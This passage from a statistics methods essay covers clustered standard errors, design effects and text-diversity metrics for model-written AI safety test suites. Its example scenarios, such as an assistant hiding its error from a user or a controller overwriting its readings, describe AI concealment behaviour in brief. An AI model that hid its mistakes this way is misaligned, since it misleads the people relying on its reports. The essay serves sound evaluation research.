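| Template averages with the t multiplier | 9.3 | −3.9% to 43.9% |
| Clustered standard error with the multiplier 1.96 | 8.5 | 3.3% to 36.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 8.5 | 5.0% to 38.3% |
| Linear hierarchical model with the t multiplier | 9.3 | −3.9% to 43.9% |

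Ignoring the templates makes far more difference than the choice among the four methods.

### Templates crossed with domains or names

Suppose the generator sets each of 40 templates in ten domains, such as accounting, farming and retail, and writes five variants for each combination. This again makes 2,000 scenarios, but now two scenarios may have similar results because they share a template or because they share a domain. The two groupings are crossed, meaning that every template appears in every domain.

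Two-way clustering accounts for both:

1. Calculate the clustered variance (the square of the clustered standard error) with templates as the clusters.
2. Calculate it again with domains as the clusters.
3. Calculate it again with each of the 400 combinations of template and domain as a cluster.
4. Add the variances for templates and domains, and subtract the variance for combinations. Pairs of scenarios that share both a template and a domain would otherwise count twice.
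5. Take the square root.

Suppose the variance of a single result is 0.09, of which 0.045 comes from templates, 0.009 from domains and 0.036 from everything else. The variance of the misbehavior rate is then 0.045/40 + 0.009/10 + 0.036/2,000, and the standard error is 4.5 points. Clustering by template alone would give 3.4, which is too low. Each template covers all ten domains equally, so an unusually tempting domain raises all 40 template rates by the same amount and doesn't affect their spread. Domains account for much less of the variance of a single result than templates do, but they add nearly as much to the variance of the misbehavior rate because there are only ten of them.

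Clustering on the 400 combinations of template and domain wrongly assumes that two accounting scenarios from different templates are independent, as are two scenarios that share a template but not a domain. In the example, it would give a standard error of about 1.2 points.

Generators reuse names, so the same cast of names can also appear in several templates. In principle, a suite with 20 casts spread over its templates would need a third grouping, by cast. But if names account for only 0.0005 of the variance, they would raise a standard error of 3.39 points to 3.42, so a researcher can usually ignore them. The calculation also doesn't need a domain term if the report's claim covers only those ten domains.

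The subtraction in two-way clustering can produce a negative variance. MacKinnon and colleagues note that one remedy is to leave out the subtraction, which gives a larger standard error. They add that the mathematical theory is less settled than for a single grouping. With three groupings, the formula has seven terms.

A different problem arises when one grouping contains another, as when 40 templates are divided among ten temptations. Clustering by template gives too small a standard error if templates with the same temptation produce similar results. Clustering by temptation leaves only ten clusters, which makes the standard error unreliable. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a cautious rule: use whichever grouping gives the largest standard error, though the intervals may then be wider than necessary.

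Economists also use placebo tests to check how they have grouped their data, and the same method works for scenario suites. A researcher attaches a meaningless label to five of the ten temptations at random, tests whether the misbehavior rate differs between labeled and unlabeled scenarios, and repeats this many times. A valid test at the 5% level should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. If a test clustered by template finds one much more often, scenarios that share a temptation probably have correlated outcomes that the test misses. In survey data on American earnings, such tests found far too many differences unless researchers clustered by state.

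### A test on real results

Formulas for clustered data are old, but few people had tested them on language model results. Qiu did so with capability benchmarks, which measure whether a model solves problems. The results therefore show how well the methods work, but not how closely results agree across variants of a safety scenario.

The main test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with 250 templates derived from 100 original questions. Each template has many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempt each problem 64 times. He then simulated evaluations that always used 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty, but drew them from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates. Each simulated evaluation had a score and an interval, and Qiu counted how often the interval contained the score on the whole pool of problems:

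| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage of a template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row because they depend on the number of problems, which stayed at 100, while the score's actual variation more than tripled. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only half the time. The template bootstrap did much better but still missed the true score in 15% of cases.

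Qiu's alternative is to take ρ from other data. A pilot on 15 other questions gave a ρ of 0.74. With ten problems per template, the widening factor is then √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. This raises the ordinary standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the actual 9.2. Widening the ordinary intervals in this way restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the designs with 50, 20 and 10 templates.

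In an earlier analysis, Qiu separated the pilot's templates from the test templates within each difficulty level. But templates at different levels often came from the same original question, so most of the pilot's questions reappeared in the test data. When he separated them by original question instead, the results for single attempts barely changed, but results for a harder kind of score got worse. A pilot for a scenario suite could have the same flaw if it used the suite's underlying templates with new names.

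Small pilots also gave less reliable predictions of how much the score would vary. With six questions, Qiu's predictions were between 38% too low and 20% too high in most splits of the data. With 15 to 24 questions, they were usually off by no more than 16%.

### Where the correction mattered less, and where it failed

Qiu's comparison of 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, gave a contrasting result. For a typical system, only 3.4% of the variance in outcomes lay between repositories. The standard deviation of scores was 7.1 points across random sets of 40 tasks and 9.0 points when the 40 tasks came from just two repositories. Ordinary intervals still covered the target 83% of the time when all 40 tasks came from one repository.

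Resampling repositories gave worse coverage than ignoring them. The bootstrap's coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. When there is only one repository, every resample is a copy of the original sample, so the interval has no width. Widening ordinary intervals with ρ from earlier systems gave 94% to 95% coverage in all these designs.

Qiu also tested the method on MATH-500, a set of competition problems with no record of which ones are related, by grouping the problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty level. When each simulated evaluation took all the problems from 12 cells, the cells gave a ρ of 0.40, and widening the intervals raised coverage from 58% to 95%. This is not evidence that problems in a cell are near-duplicates, because the mix of subjects and levels changed from one evaluation to the next, which changed the score. When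 Qiu kept the mix fixed, ordinary intervals covered the target 99% of the time.

The design effect formula fits any grouping that explains some of the variance, whatever the reason. In a safety suite, a high ρ for domains might mean only that the model misbehaves more in accounting than in farming. If every version of the suite has the same share of accounting scenarios, this difference doesn't make the misbehavior rate vary between versions. Qiu recommends fixing such features first, then calculating ρ for the sources that can still change.

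The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. The widened intervals covered the target only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilots' estimates of ρ ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions they contained. Qiu suggests that the pilots may have been too small for this kind of score, or that the simple formula may have left out features of the sampling that matter more for it, but he couldn't fully separate the two causes.

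A correction that works for the average rate may not work for a score that, for example, counts a scenario as a failure if the model misbehaves in any of 16 rollouts. Qiu recommends labeling intervals for such scores as uncalibrated.

### Why a small number of templates causes trouble

Having few templates causes three problems. The first is that the researcher calculates the overall rate from the same templates. The templates' rates are therefore always somewhat closer to it than to the true rate, so their deviations from it are too small. The G/(G − 1) correction fixes this when the templates are of equal size.

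A standard error estimated from a few templates is also imprecise. Even if template rates were normally distributed, the estimate would typically be off by about 32% with six templates and about 11% with 40. The t multiplier allows for this imprecision, but it assumes that the rates are normally distributed.

The most serious problem is that a small sample may miss the templates in which the model misbehaves. In the extreme case where the true rate is 10% and the model misbehaves in either all variants of a template or none, a clustered interval with the t multiplier covers the true rate about 91% of the time for the suite of 2,000, compared with 21% for the binomial interval. Nearly all of the clustered interval's failures come from suites in which the model misbehaves in at most one template, so the observed differences between templates understate the true variation.

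Uneven cluster sizes make all of this worse. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the usual clustered tests can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favorable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavorable ones, and they reject rules such as "50 clusters are enough." In one simulation with half of all observations in a single cluster, tests at the 5% level wrongly found an effect nearly half the time, even with 201 clusters. This imbalance occurs in real data when American companies are clustered by state of incorporation, because about half are in Delaware. It can also occur in a scenario suite if the model that wrote it reused one plot far more than the others.

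Tiny clusters add little. A suite with five large templates and 15 templates that have only a handful of variants each behaves almost like a suite with five templates, even though it has 20.

Dropping one template at a time shows how much the result depends on each. In the small suite, leaving out template A lowers the misbehavior rate from 20% to 12%, while leaving out any other template changes it by at most four percentage points. A reader should know that template A accounts for half of the misbehaviors.

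### Small-sample corrections

CR2, which MacKinnon and colleagues call CV2, adjusts each template's deviations more the more the template influences the overall rate. For a simple misbehavior rate, it sums each template's deviations, squares the total, and divides by one minus the template's share of the scenarios. If one of six templates has half the scenarios, CR2 doubles that template's squared total, whereas the usual correction multiplies every template's squared total by 1.2.

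A related method, the jackknife or CV3, adds up the squared differences between each leave-one-out rate and the overall rate, multiplies the sum by (G − 1)/G and takes the square root. In the example with one dominant template, it multiplies that template's squared total by about 3.3. MacKinnon and colleagues find that CV3 usually gives the most reliable tests, though they are sometimes too cautious. If all templates have the same size, CR2, CV3 and the usual correction give the same standard error for a misbehavior rate, which is 9.3 points in the small suite. Generating the same number of variants for every template therefore avoids much of the difficulty.

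The wild cluster bootstrap keeps all the templates in every repetition and changes the sign of their deviations instead. To test whether the true rate could be 10%, for example:

1. Subtract 0.1 from every result.
2. Flip a coin for each template. On tails, reverse the signs of all the deviations in that template.
3. Calculate the average deviation and divide it by its clustered standard error, which gives a t-statistic.
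4. Repeat the coin flips thousands of times, and count how often the artificial t-statistics are larger in size than the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, reject the 10%.
5. To get an interval, repeat the whole test for other possible rates and keep all those that it doesn't reject.

Because whole templates change sign together, the agreement within each template stays intact. The method also corrects for some of the unreliability of the standard error, since the artificial t-statistics are computed with equally unreliable standard errors. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a version of it for almost every analysis of clustered data, at least as a check.

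The wild cluster bootstrap can't make up for a very small number of templates. Six templates allow only 64 combinations of random signs, and reversing every sign leaves the size of the t-statistic unchanged, so the test has only 32 distinct outcomes. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the version with random signs also fails when clusters vary so widely that a few of them dominate the total, however many clusters there are. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) proposes several new variants of the method and notes that the usual clustered tests are unreliable when a few clusters are very large or when a treatment reaches only a few clusters.

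The second situation can arise when a researcher makes a change to only one or two templates, such as adding the sentence about the change log. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that if only one cluster receives a treatment, the usual standard error of the treatment's effect can be too small by a factor of five or more. Having many other templates in the suite doesn't correct this.

### A case where clustering changed nothing

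*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judge models change their verdicts when the instruction is reworded. Its benchmark has 880 items in four tasks, and many items share a source. For example, the 250 items on the relevance of search results come from 50 topics, and the 250 on the coherence of summaries come from 92 documents.

Resampling whole sources, instead of treating each item as the unit, moved no average by more than 0.001 and widened no interval by more than 0.002. The measured effects were losses in agreement of 0.03 to 0.18, so the change was negligible.

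The likely reason is that they measured a difference, subtracting a judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across two wordings of the same item. If a topic is hard, both rates fall, so the topic's effect mostly cancels. A comparison between two versions of a scenario may benefit in the same way, but a plain misbehavior rate has no second rate to subtract.

An earlier version of the check read the groups from the items' names and, for two of the four tasks, treated each item as its own group. For those tasks, it therefore printed the original interval again under the label "source-clustered." Comparing the number of clusters with the number of items would have revealed the mistake.

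Bellibatlu and colleagues also grouped the judges by the company that trained them, since models from one company share data and training methods. The 25 judges come from eight companies, with seven from a single company. This grouping made the standard errors 1.37 to 1.63 times larger. The loss of agreement exceeded the threshold for a meaningful effect on all four tasks when the judges were treated as independent, but on only two when they were grouped by company.

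## Measuring diversity from the text

To compute a clustered standard error, a researcher needs to know which template each scenario belongs to, but many suites lack this information. The generator may have written every scenario in a separate request, or the suite may be a published file of 2,000 texts with no record of how they were written. Researchers then often turn to a diversity metric computed from the texts alone. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the tested model. For the same reason, it can't show whether the model's results agree from one scenario to the next, which the effective sample size depends on.

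### Four sentences

Four sentences can stand in for a suite:

- The assistant hides its error from Joan.
- The assistant hides its error from Owen.
- A bookkeeping program conceals one mistake.
- The pump controller overwrites its readings.

The Owen sentence only changes a name. The bookkeeping sentence retells the Joan sentence in new words, and the pump sentence moves the same kind of concealment to the vineyard. The table compares each pair by Jaccard overlap and cosine similarity. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words the two sentences share, divided by the number that appear in either. The cosine similarities are invented, but they follow the pattern one would expect from an embedding model that represents meaning.

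| Pair | Shared words | Jaccard overlap | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan and Owen | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Joan and bookkeeping | 0 of 13 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Owen and bookkeeping | 0 of 13 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Joan and pump | 2 of 11 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Owen and pump | 2 of 11 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Bookkeeping and pump | 0 of 12 | 0 | 0.3 |

### Words and phrases

The mean Jaccard overlap of the six pairs is 0.19. *PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) gives formulas for two other common lexical metrics. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in the whole set divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The four sentences have 26 words, 18 of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.69. They have 22 two-word sequences, 17 of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.77.

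Self-BLEU uses BLEU, a score that compares a text with reference texts, originally for judging machine translations. For each sentence, the other three serve as references:

1. Count how many of the sentence's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a reference. For the Joan sentence, these are 6 of 7, 5 of 6, 4 of 5 and 3 of 4.
2. Take the geometric mean of the four shares, which is 0.81. The Owen sentence has the same score.
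3. Average over all sentences. The bookkeeping and pump sentences share no four-word sequence with any other, so without smoothing they score zero. Self-BLEU for the set is 0.40, and a lower value means more diversity.

These metrics are good at detecting a copied sentence template with a new name, but they fail when a scenario is reworded. The bookkeeping sentence scores as the most original of the four on all of them, although it tells the same story as the Joan sentence.

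An experiment by Ba and colleagues shows the same weakness. They took pairs of different solutions to 90 problems, mostly mathematics olympiad questions, and had a language model replace the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other's steps. The two solutions then followed the same reasoning, but distinct-1 rose by 0.5%. Distinct-2 fell by 6%, though it fell in only 53 of the 90 problems.

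In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) measured the diversity of image captions, using overlapping word sequences as the measure of similarity. Five captions that different people had written for the same picture counted, on average, as 4.88 distinct ones. That is a fair measure of how much the wording varies, but all five captions describe one picture.

Lexical metrics also depend on the amount of text. A suite of 2,000 scenarios uses "the" and "assistant" far more often than a suite of 100, so its distinct-1 will be lower even if its plots are just as varied.

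### Averages and nearest neighbors

Embeddings partly solve the rewording problem, since they raise the similarity of the Joan and bookkeeping sentences from 0 to 0.7. The simplest summary is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs, which is 3.2/6 = 0.53 for the four sentences. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) collected 21 measures of this kind. They recommend against using the mean, although they found that researchers use it most often, usually as a mean distance (one minus the similarity).

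Copies barely change the mean similarity, as with the average for *SOTOPIA-TOM*. If the suite of 2,000 consisted of 40 unrelated texts, each appearing 50 times, its mean similarity would be 0.025, compared with 0 for 2,000 unrelated texts.

This happens with real data too. Friedman and Dieng compared several models that generate molecules. One, a hidden Markov model, ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity, although it produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. It ranked last on their own metric, explained below.

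The distance to the nearest neighbor is more sensitive to copies. It is 0.1 for the Joan and Owen sentences, 0.3 for the bookkeeping sentence and 0.7 for the pump sentence, with a mean of 0.30. But it depends only on the closest match, not on how many matches there are. The mean is zero both for a suite of 40 texts with 50 copies each and for a suite of 1,000 texts with two copies each, although at ρ = 1 their effective sample sizes would be 40 and 1,000.

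### Counting clusters

A researcher could instead count groups directly by linking any two texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The four sentences then form four clusters at a threshold of 0.95, three at 0.85, two at 0.6 and one at 0.25. The count depends on the threshold, and the texts don't show which count is right.

With other algorithms, the count depends on other settings. K-means requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters beforehand, so it can't discover that number. Lingo and Chhajer's count of related ideas changed with the minimum group size. Su and colleagues note that K-means also depends on a random starting point, and that UMAP, which compresses embeddings into a few dimensions, can give a different result each time.

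A cluster count is more useful if the researcher repeats it over a range of settings. If a suite has about 40 clusters at every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, the groups are clearly separate. If the count falls from 1,500 to 12 over the same range, the suite probably has no natural number of groups.

### How soon repeats appear

The birthday paradox is that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays. In general, repeats become likely once a sample is about as large as the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang used this relationship in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) to estimate how many different images an image generator could produce. If samples of size s usually contain a duplicate, the generator can probably produce about s² different images.

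*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a test that used an automated measure of similarity to find possible duplicates among generated faces. For two of the generators, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that each drew from a pool of about 160,000 faces.

The test is convenient for scenario generators because it needs few samples. If a generator has 40 equally likely plots, a repeat is more likely than not after eight separate requests. With 10,000 plots, it takes about 120 requests. A researcher can therefore learn a lot about a generator from a pilot of 100 scenarios before paying for 2,000.

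Counting all repeats gives a better estimate than noting whether there are any. Suppose a pilot of 50 scenarios contains 31 pairs with the same plot. There are 1,225 possible pairs, so the chance that two scenarios match is about 1 in 40, and the pool behaves like 40 equally likely plots. *Practical Estimation of Renyi Entropy* (2020) analyzes this method, which estimates the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outcomes.

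If the plots are not equally likely, the estimate can be far below the true number. A generator that uses one plot half the time and spreads the other half over 10,000 plots will produce matching pairs about 25% of the time, so the estimate will be 4. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* acknowledges this and argues that such unevenness is itself a failure of the generator. The low figure is the relevant one for scenario suites, because at ρ = 1 the effective sample size is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of the templates. If one template fills half the suite, the effective sample size cannot exceed four.

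The method requires someone to decide what counts as a repeat. If the Joan and Owen sentences count as the same, a sample of four contains a repeat and the rule gives a pool of about 16. Otherwise, the sample contains no repeat.

### Estimating the plots not yet seen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, because a survey always misses some rare ones. The Chao1 estimator infers how many are missing from the number of species that appeared once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

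missing species ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

Many species seen only once suggest a long tail of rare ones. If species k turns up on average μ times in a survey of a given size, its chances of being seen zero, one and two times are close to e^(−μ), μe^(−μ) and (μ²/2)e^(−μ). Adding these up over all species gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of species missed, seen once and seen twice. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂ whatever the values of μ. The estimator is therefore a lower bound and makes no assumption about how common each species is.

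*The Rest is Silence* (2025) applies Chao1 to music and stresses that the researcher must first convincingly justify what counts as a species. For scenarios, the natural choice is the plot. If the Joan and Owen sentences share a plot, the four sentences contain three plots, two that appear once and one that appears twice. The formula then gives 2²/2 = 2 missing plots, or five in total. If the bookkeeping sentence also shares that plot, no plot appears exactly twice, and the formula divides by zero.

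A more realistic pilot might have 100 scenarios from separate requests, with 30 distinct plots, of which 12 appear once and eight twice. Chao1 then gives at least nine missing plots, so the pilot contains at most 30 of 39, or 77%. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) reports the same kind of maximum share for catalogues of medieval chants, to help compilers judge how much remains to be found. *STADS* (2018) applies species estimators to software testing.

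*Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) tested a newer estimator on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them different. From 20% of the text, the estimator accurately estimated the number of different words in the whole play, and it did better than Chao's and other established methods. Scenarios are harder to count this way, because two versions of a plot are harder to recognize as the same than two copies of a word.

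These estimators assume a random sample, so they fail for a suite that a researcher built from templates. In the suite of 2,000, every template appears 50 times because the researcher's instructions set the counts, so the lack of templates that appear only once or twice is not evidence that none are missing. The real sample is the 40 templates. If they are all different, the birthday calculation shows that a pool of fewer than about 260 equally likely templates is improbable, because 40 draws from a smaller pool would contain a repeat more than 95% of the time.

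The size of the pool shows how narrow a population the misbehavior rate describes, as it did for the earlier generator with only 40 plots. It is also a different quantity from the effective sample size.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score combines the ecologists' idea of counting species with a measure of similarity, so nobody has to sort the texts into groups. The calculation has four steps:

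1. Build a matrix K with a row and a column for each of the n texts. Each entry is the similarity of two texts, and the entries on the diagonal are 1.
2. Divide every entry by n and find the n eigenvalues of the result. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix divides into independent patterns. Here they show how much of the set each pattern accounts for.
3. Treat the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ as probabilities. This is possible if the similarity function is positive semidefinite, as cosine similarity is, because the eigenvalues are then never negative and always add up to 1.
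4. Calculate their entropy, −Σ λ log λ, and take the exponential:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all n texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1. If every pair of texts has a similarity of 0, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Friedman and Dieng therefore interpret the score as the effective number of different items in the set.

The eigenvalues for the four sentences are 0.674, 0.211, 0.090 and 0.025. Their entropy is 0.903, so the Vendi score is 2.47. This is a sensible result for two nearly identical sentences, a paraphrase and a different story, but it depends entirely on the invented similarities. Friedman and Dieng warn that if the similarity function is too sensitive, every set will look diverse, and if it isn't sensitive enough, none will.

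For 40 unrelated texts with 50 exact copies of each, the matrix has exactly 40 eigenvalues above zero, each equal to its group's share of the suite, 50/2,000 = 1/40. The entropy is log 40 and the Vendi score is 40. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) prove the general version in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, where groups of any size produce one eigenvalue each, equal to the group's share.

The score looks like an effective sample size, and a reader could easily take it for one. But the effective sample size of this suite depends on the tested model:

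| Behavior of the model | ρ | Vendi score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts the same way on the same text | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Acts partly according to the text, partly at random | 0.5 | 40 | 78 |
| Misbehaves at random, equally often on every text | 0 | 40 | 2,000 |

The score is correct if the text completely determines the model's behavior. Otherwise it is too low, by up to a factor of 50.

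### From similarity to correlation

The two quantities are closely related mathematically. Pasarkar and Dieng define a whole family of Vendi scores with an order q, where the original has order 1. Higher orders give more weight to common items and lower orders more weight to rare ones. A higher order never gives a higher score. The score of order 2 has a simple form:

1. Setting q to 2 in their formula gives one divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, 1/Σλᵢ².
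2. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries. The entries here are Kᵢⱼ/n, so Σλᵢ² = ΣKᵢⱼ²/n².
3. The order-2 score is therefore n²/ΣKᵢⱼ², where the sum covers all n² ordered pairs, including each text with itself.

The effective sample size is n²/S, where S is the sum, over the same pairs, of the correlations between results. So the order-2 Vendi score is the effective sample size with squared similarities in place of correlations. The two are equal if the squared similarities and the correlations have the same sum. For this to hold in every suite, each pair's correlation would have to equal its squared similarity.

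For example, suppose any two variants of the same template have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and scenarios from different templates have a similarity of 0. The squared similarity within a template is about 0.5, so the order-2 score for the suite of 2,000 scenarios is 78, the same as the effective sample size at ρ = 0.5. The original order-1 score would be about 223.

There is no reason to expect this match in practice. A squared similarity can't be negative, but the correlation between the two Harrow Freight versions that differ in the sentence about the change log was −0.11. An embedding model might give that pair a similarity of 0.98, and Harrow Freight and the vineyard 0.3, which would imply correlations of 0.96 and 0.09. If the tested model hides its mistake in both settings for the same reason, 0.09 could be much too low. The similarities also stay the same when a researcher tests a different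 model, while ρ can change from about 0 to about 0.8.

### Why the scale matters

Embedding models rarely give unrelated texts a similarity of 0. Scenarios in a suite have a common brief, a common format and often some standard instructions, all of which tend to raise the similarity of every pair. Suppose that all pairs in a suite of 2,000 have the same cosine similarity:

| Similarity of every pair | Order-2 Vendi score | Order-1 Vendi score |
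|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1,291 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 376 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 89 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 18 |

In each row, every scenario is equally similar to all the others, so nothing suggests groups of near-duplicates, and the test results could even be fully independent. But at a similarity of 0.5, the order-2 score is 4 and the order-1 score is 89. As the suite grows, the order-2 score approaches one divided by the squared similarity, so it would also be about 4 for 200,000 such scenarios.

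A score of 89 for a suite of 2,000 could therefore mean that the generator repeats itself a lot or that the embedding model gives high similarities to everything. To tell the two apart, a researcher can use the same embedding model to score a set of the same size and format that people wrote on clearly different subjects.

With cosine similarity, the score also can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, because the matrix can't have more nonzero eigenvalues than that. Friedman and Dieng's image embeddings had 2,048 dimensions, so no set of images could score above 2,048. MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular text model, produces embeddings with 384, so the suite of 2,000 would score at most 384 even if every scenario were completely different.

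### Testing the metrics

Su and colleagues tested all 21 of their measures on sets of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. For each property, they made five sets and checked whether each measure put them in the right order. They did this with artificial data and with sentences from Wikipedia articles on different topics.

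Several measures performed nearly perfectly on the artificial data, but none did on the sentences. Averaged over the three properties, the mean pairwise distance lost about half its correlation with the correct order. Graph entropy, which measures how evenly each text's distances to all the others are distributed, did best on the sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The mean distance to the nearest neighbor reached 0.82 and the order-1 Vendi score 0.77. To measure the number of categories, which is closest to the number of templates, the paper recommends the nearest-neighbor distance or the total length of the shortest network that connects all the texts.

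The test only checks whether a measure puts the sets in the right order, so a measure can do well and still give a meaningless number. The items were single sentences, while a scenario can run to several pages. Results also varied between embedding models, and a model that represents writing style couldn't detect differences in topic.

PLDiv, a 2026 metric from Ba and colleagues, uses that shortest connecting network. Each text starts as its own group. As a distance threshold rises from zero, two groups merge when it reaches the distance between their closest members. PLDiv is one quarter of the sum of the squared merger distances. The four sentences merge at distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, so the score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.49)/4 = 0.15. Because of the squaring, the pump sentence accounts for more than 80% of the total.

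In a test on near-duplicates, up to 75% of 400 instructions from Dolly, a public collection for training language models, were replaced with instructions similar to the remaining ones. The score fell steadily, from 115.5 to 92.7, and tracked the share of non-redundant instructions more closely than the Vendi score and five other metrics did. The metric therefore looks useful for detecting a trend, but it can't be used to count independent instructions, because the score fell by only 20% when 75% of the instructions had become redundant. The replacements were also not very close to the instructions they resembled. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.1 for random pairs in the same category.

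PLDiv ignores exact copies, since a copy merges at a distance of zero. A suite of 40 texts with 50 copies each scores the same as the 40 texts alone, and so does a suite with 1,961 copies of one text and one copy of each of the others. These two suites are very different for measuring a misbehavior rate, because a single situation almost entirely determines the rate in the second. Ba and colleagues found that copies also matter for human judgments of diversity. PLDiv matched people's ratings less well on a story-writing task, where more than half of the sets contained exact copies. On the 85 sets without copies, it matched slightly better than the other metrics, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63 compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for the Vendi score.

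Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSynth*, propose a metric for model-written test questions, as part of a system that generates coding problems. They define diversity as the entropy of the distribution from which the embeddings come, which is high when the embeddings are spread out and low when they are bunched together. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compress the embeddings of all the suites under comparison into 8 to 12 dimensions in a single run of UMAP, because separate runs aren't comparable.
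2. Draw the same number of texts, N, from each suite. Larger suites have closer neighbors and would otherwise get lower scores.
3. For each text, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, where k is 2% to 4% of N.
4. Average the logarithms of these distances, multiply by the number of dimensions, and add a constant that depends on N, k and the number of dimensions.

Garg and colleagues checked the metric against common sense. Collections of varied programming problems scored higher than MBPP, a set of simple, rather repetitive ones, and whole collections scored higher than most single-topic subsets. They didn't test whether a higher score goes with less agreement between a model's results. They present the method's lack of model evaluations as an advantage.

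The choice of k matters greatly for a suite with templates. For 2,000 scenarios, the recommended range is 40 to 80. If every template has 50 near-copies, a scenario's 40th neighbor is one of its own variants, so the distance is very small and its logarithm is a large negative number. The 60th neighbor belongs to another template, so a score computed with k = 60 does not reflect the near-copies. Two researchers who both follow the recommendation could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same suite.

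### Using the metrics on a suite without labels

Diversity metrics can compare two suites if the researcher keeps everything else the same. If two suites have 500 scenarios of similar length on the same behavior, and the same embedding model gives Vendi scores of 60 and 20, the first suite is probably more varied. The scores don't show that it has three times as many independent cases.

Text-based diversity measures can also show when a generator has started to repeat itself. A researcher can track the share of near-duplicates in each new batch, much as Lingo and Chhajer did, and revise the brief when that share rises. This works even though the scale is arbitrary, because each batch is compared with the same generator's earlier output.

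Text similarity is probably most useful for finding candidate clusters. The researcher links similar scenarios, reads a sample of the groups to check whether they share a template, and uses the groups to compute a clustered standard error. Repeating the calculation at several similarity thresholds shows how much the result depends on the grouping. Scenarios such as Harrow Freight and the vineyard will usually stay in separate groups, so the standard error may still be too small.

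After running the tested model on the suite, the researcher can check whether similar scenarios tend to get the same result. To estimate the correlation for pairs in a given range of similarity, the researcher multiplies the two results' deviations from the overall rate p, averages the products over those pairs, and divides by p(1 − p). Suppose that in the suite of 2,000, the 50,000 most similar pairs have a correlation of 0.4, the next 200,000 have 0.05, and the rest have none. The correlations over all ordered pairs, including each scenario with itself, add up to 2,000 + 2 × (20,000 + 10,000) = 62,000, so the effective sample size is 2,000²/62,000, or about 65. Ignoring the correlation among the 200,000 weakly related pairs would give 95, so a threshold that catches only obvious near-duplicates can miss a substantial part of the correlation.

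This calculation needs a cutoff beyond which the researcher assumes a correlation of zero, because deviations from a suite's own average always add up to zero and the estimated correlations over all pairs therefore cancel out exactly. If scenarios with very different texts have correlated results, the estimated number of independent test cases will be too high, and only new scenarios or a better understanding of why the model misbehaves could reveal the error.

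## Removing near-duplicates and what that does to the rate

Researchers often respond to repetition with deduplication, which means comparing items and removing those too similar to others already kept. Most of the methods come from preparing training data, where developers remove repeated web pages so that a model learns more from the same amount of computation. In a test suite, removing items can also change the misbehavior rate.

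### Matching the text

The simplest method finds identical texts:

1. Normalize each scenario, for example by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces.
2. Run the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Identical texts always get the same fingerprint, and different texts almost never do.
3. Keep one scenario for each fingerprint.

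Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, reduced 184.9 billion web pages to 41.4 billion by hashing whole documents. A generator rarely writes the same long scenario twice, so hashing will usually remove little from a suite. It removes more if names, dates and amounts are first replaced with placeholders. The sentences in which the assistant hides its error from Joan and from Owen then get the same hash, but rewording a single phrase still changes it.

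MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing finds texts that overlap heavily without being identical. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used a version that works roughly as follows:

1. List the five-word sequences in each text. The similarity s of two texts is the Jaccard overlap of their lists.
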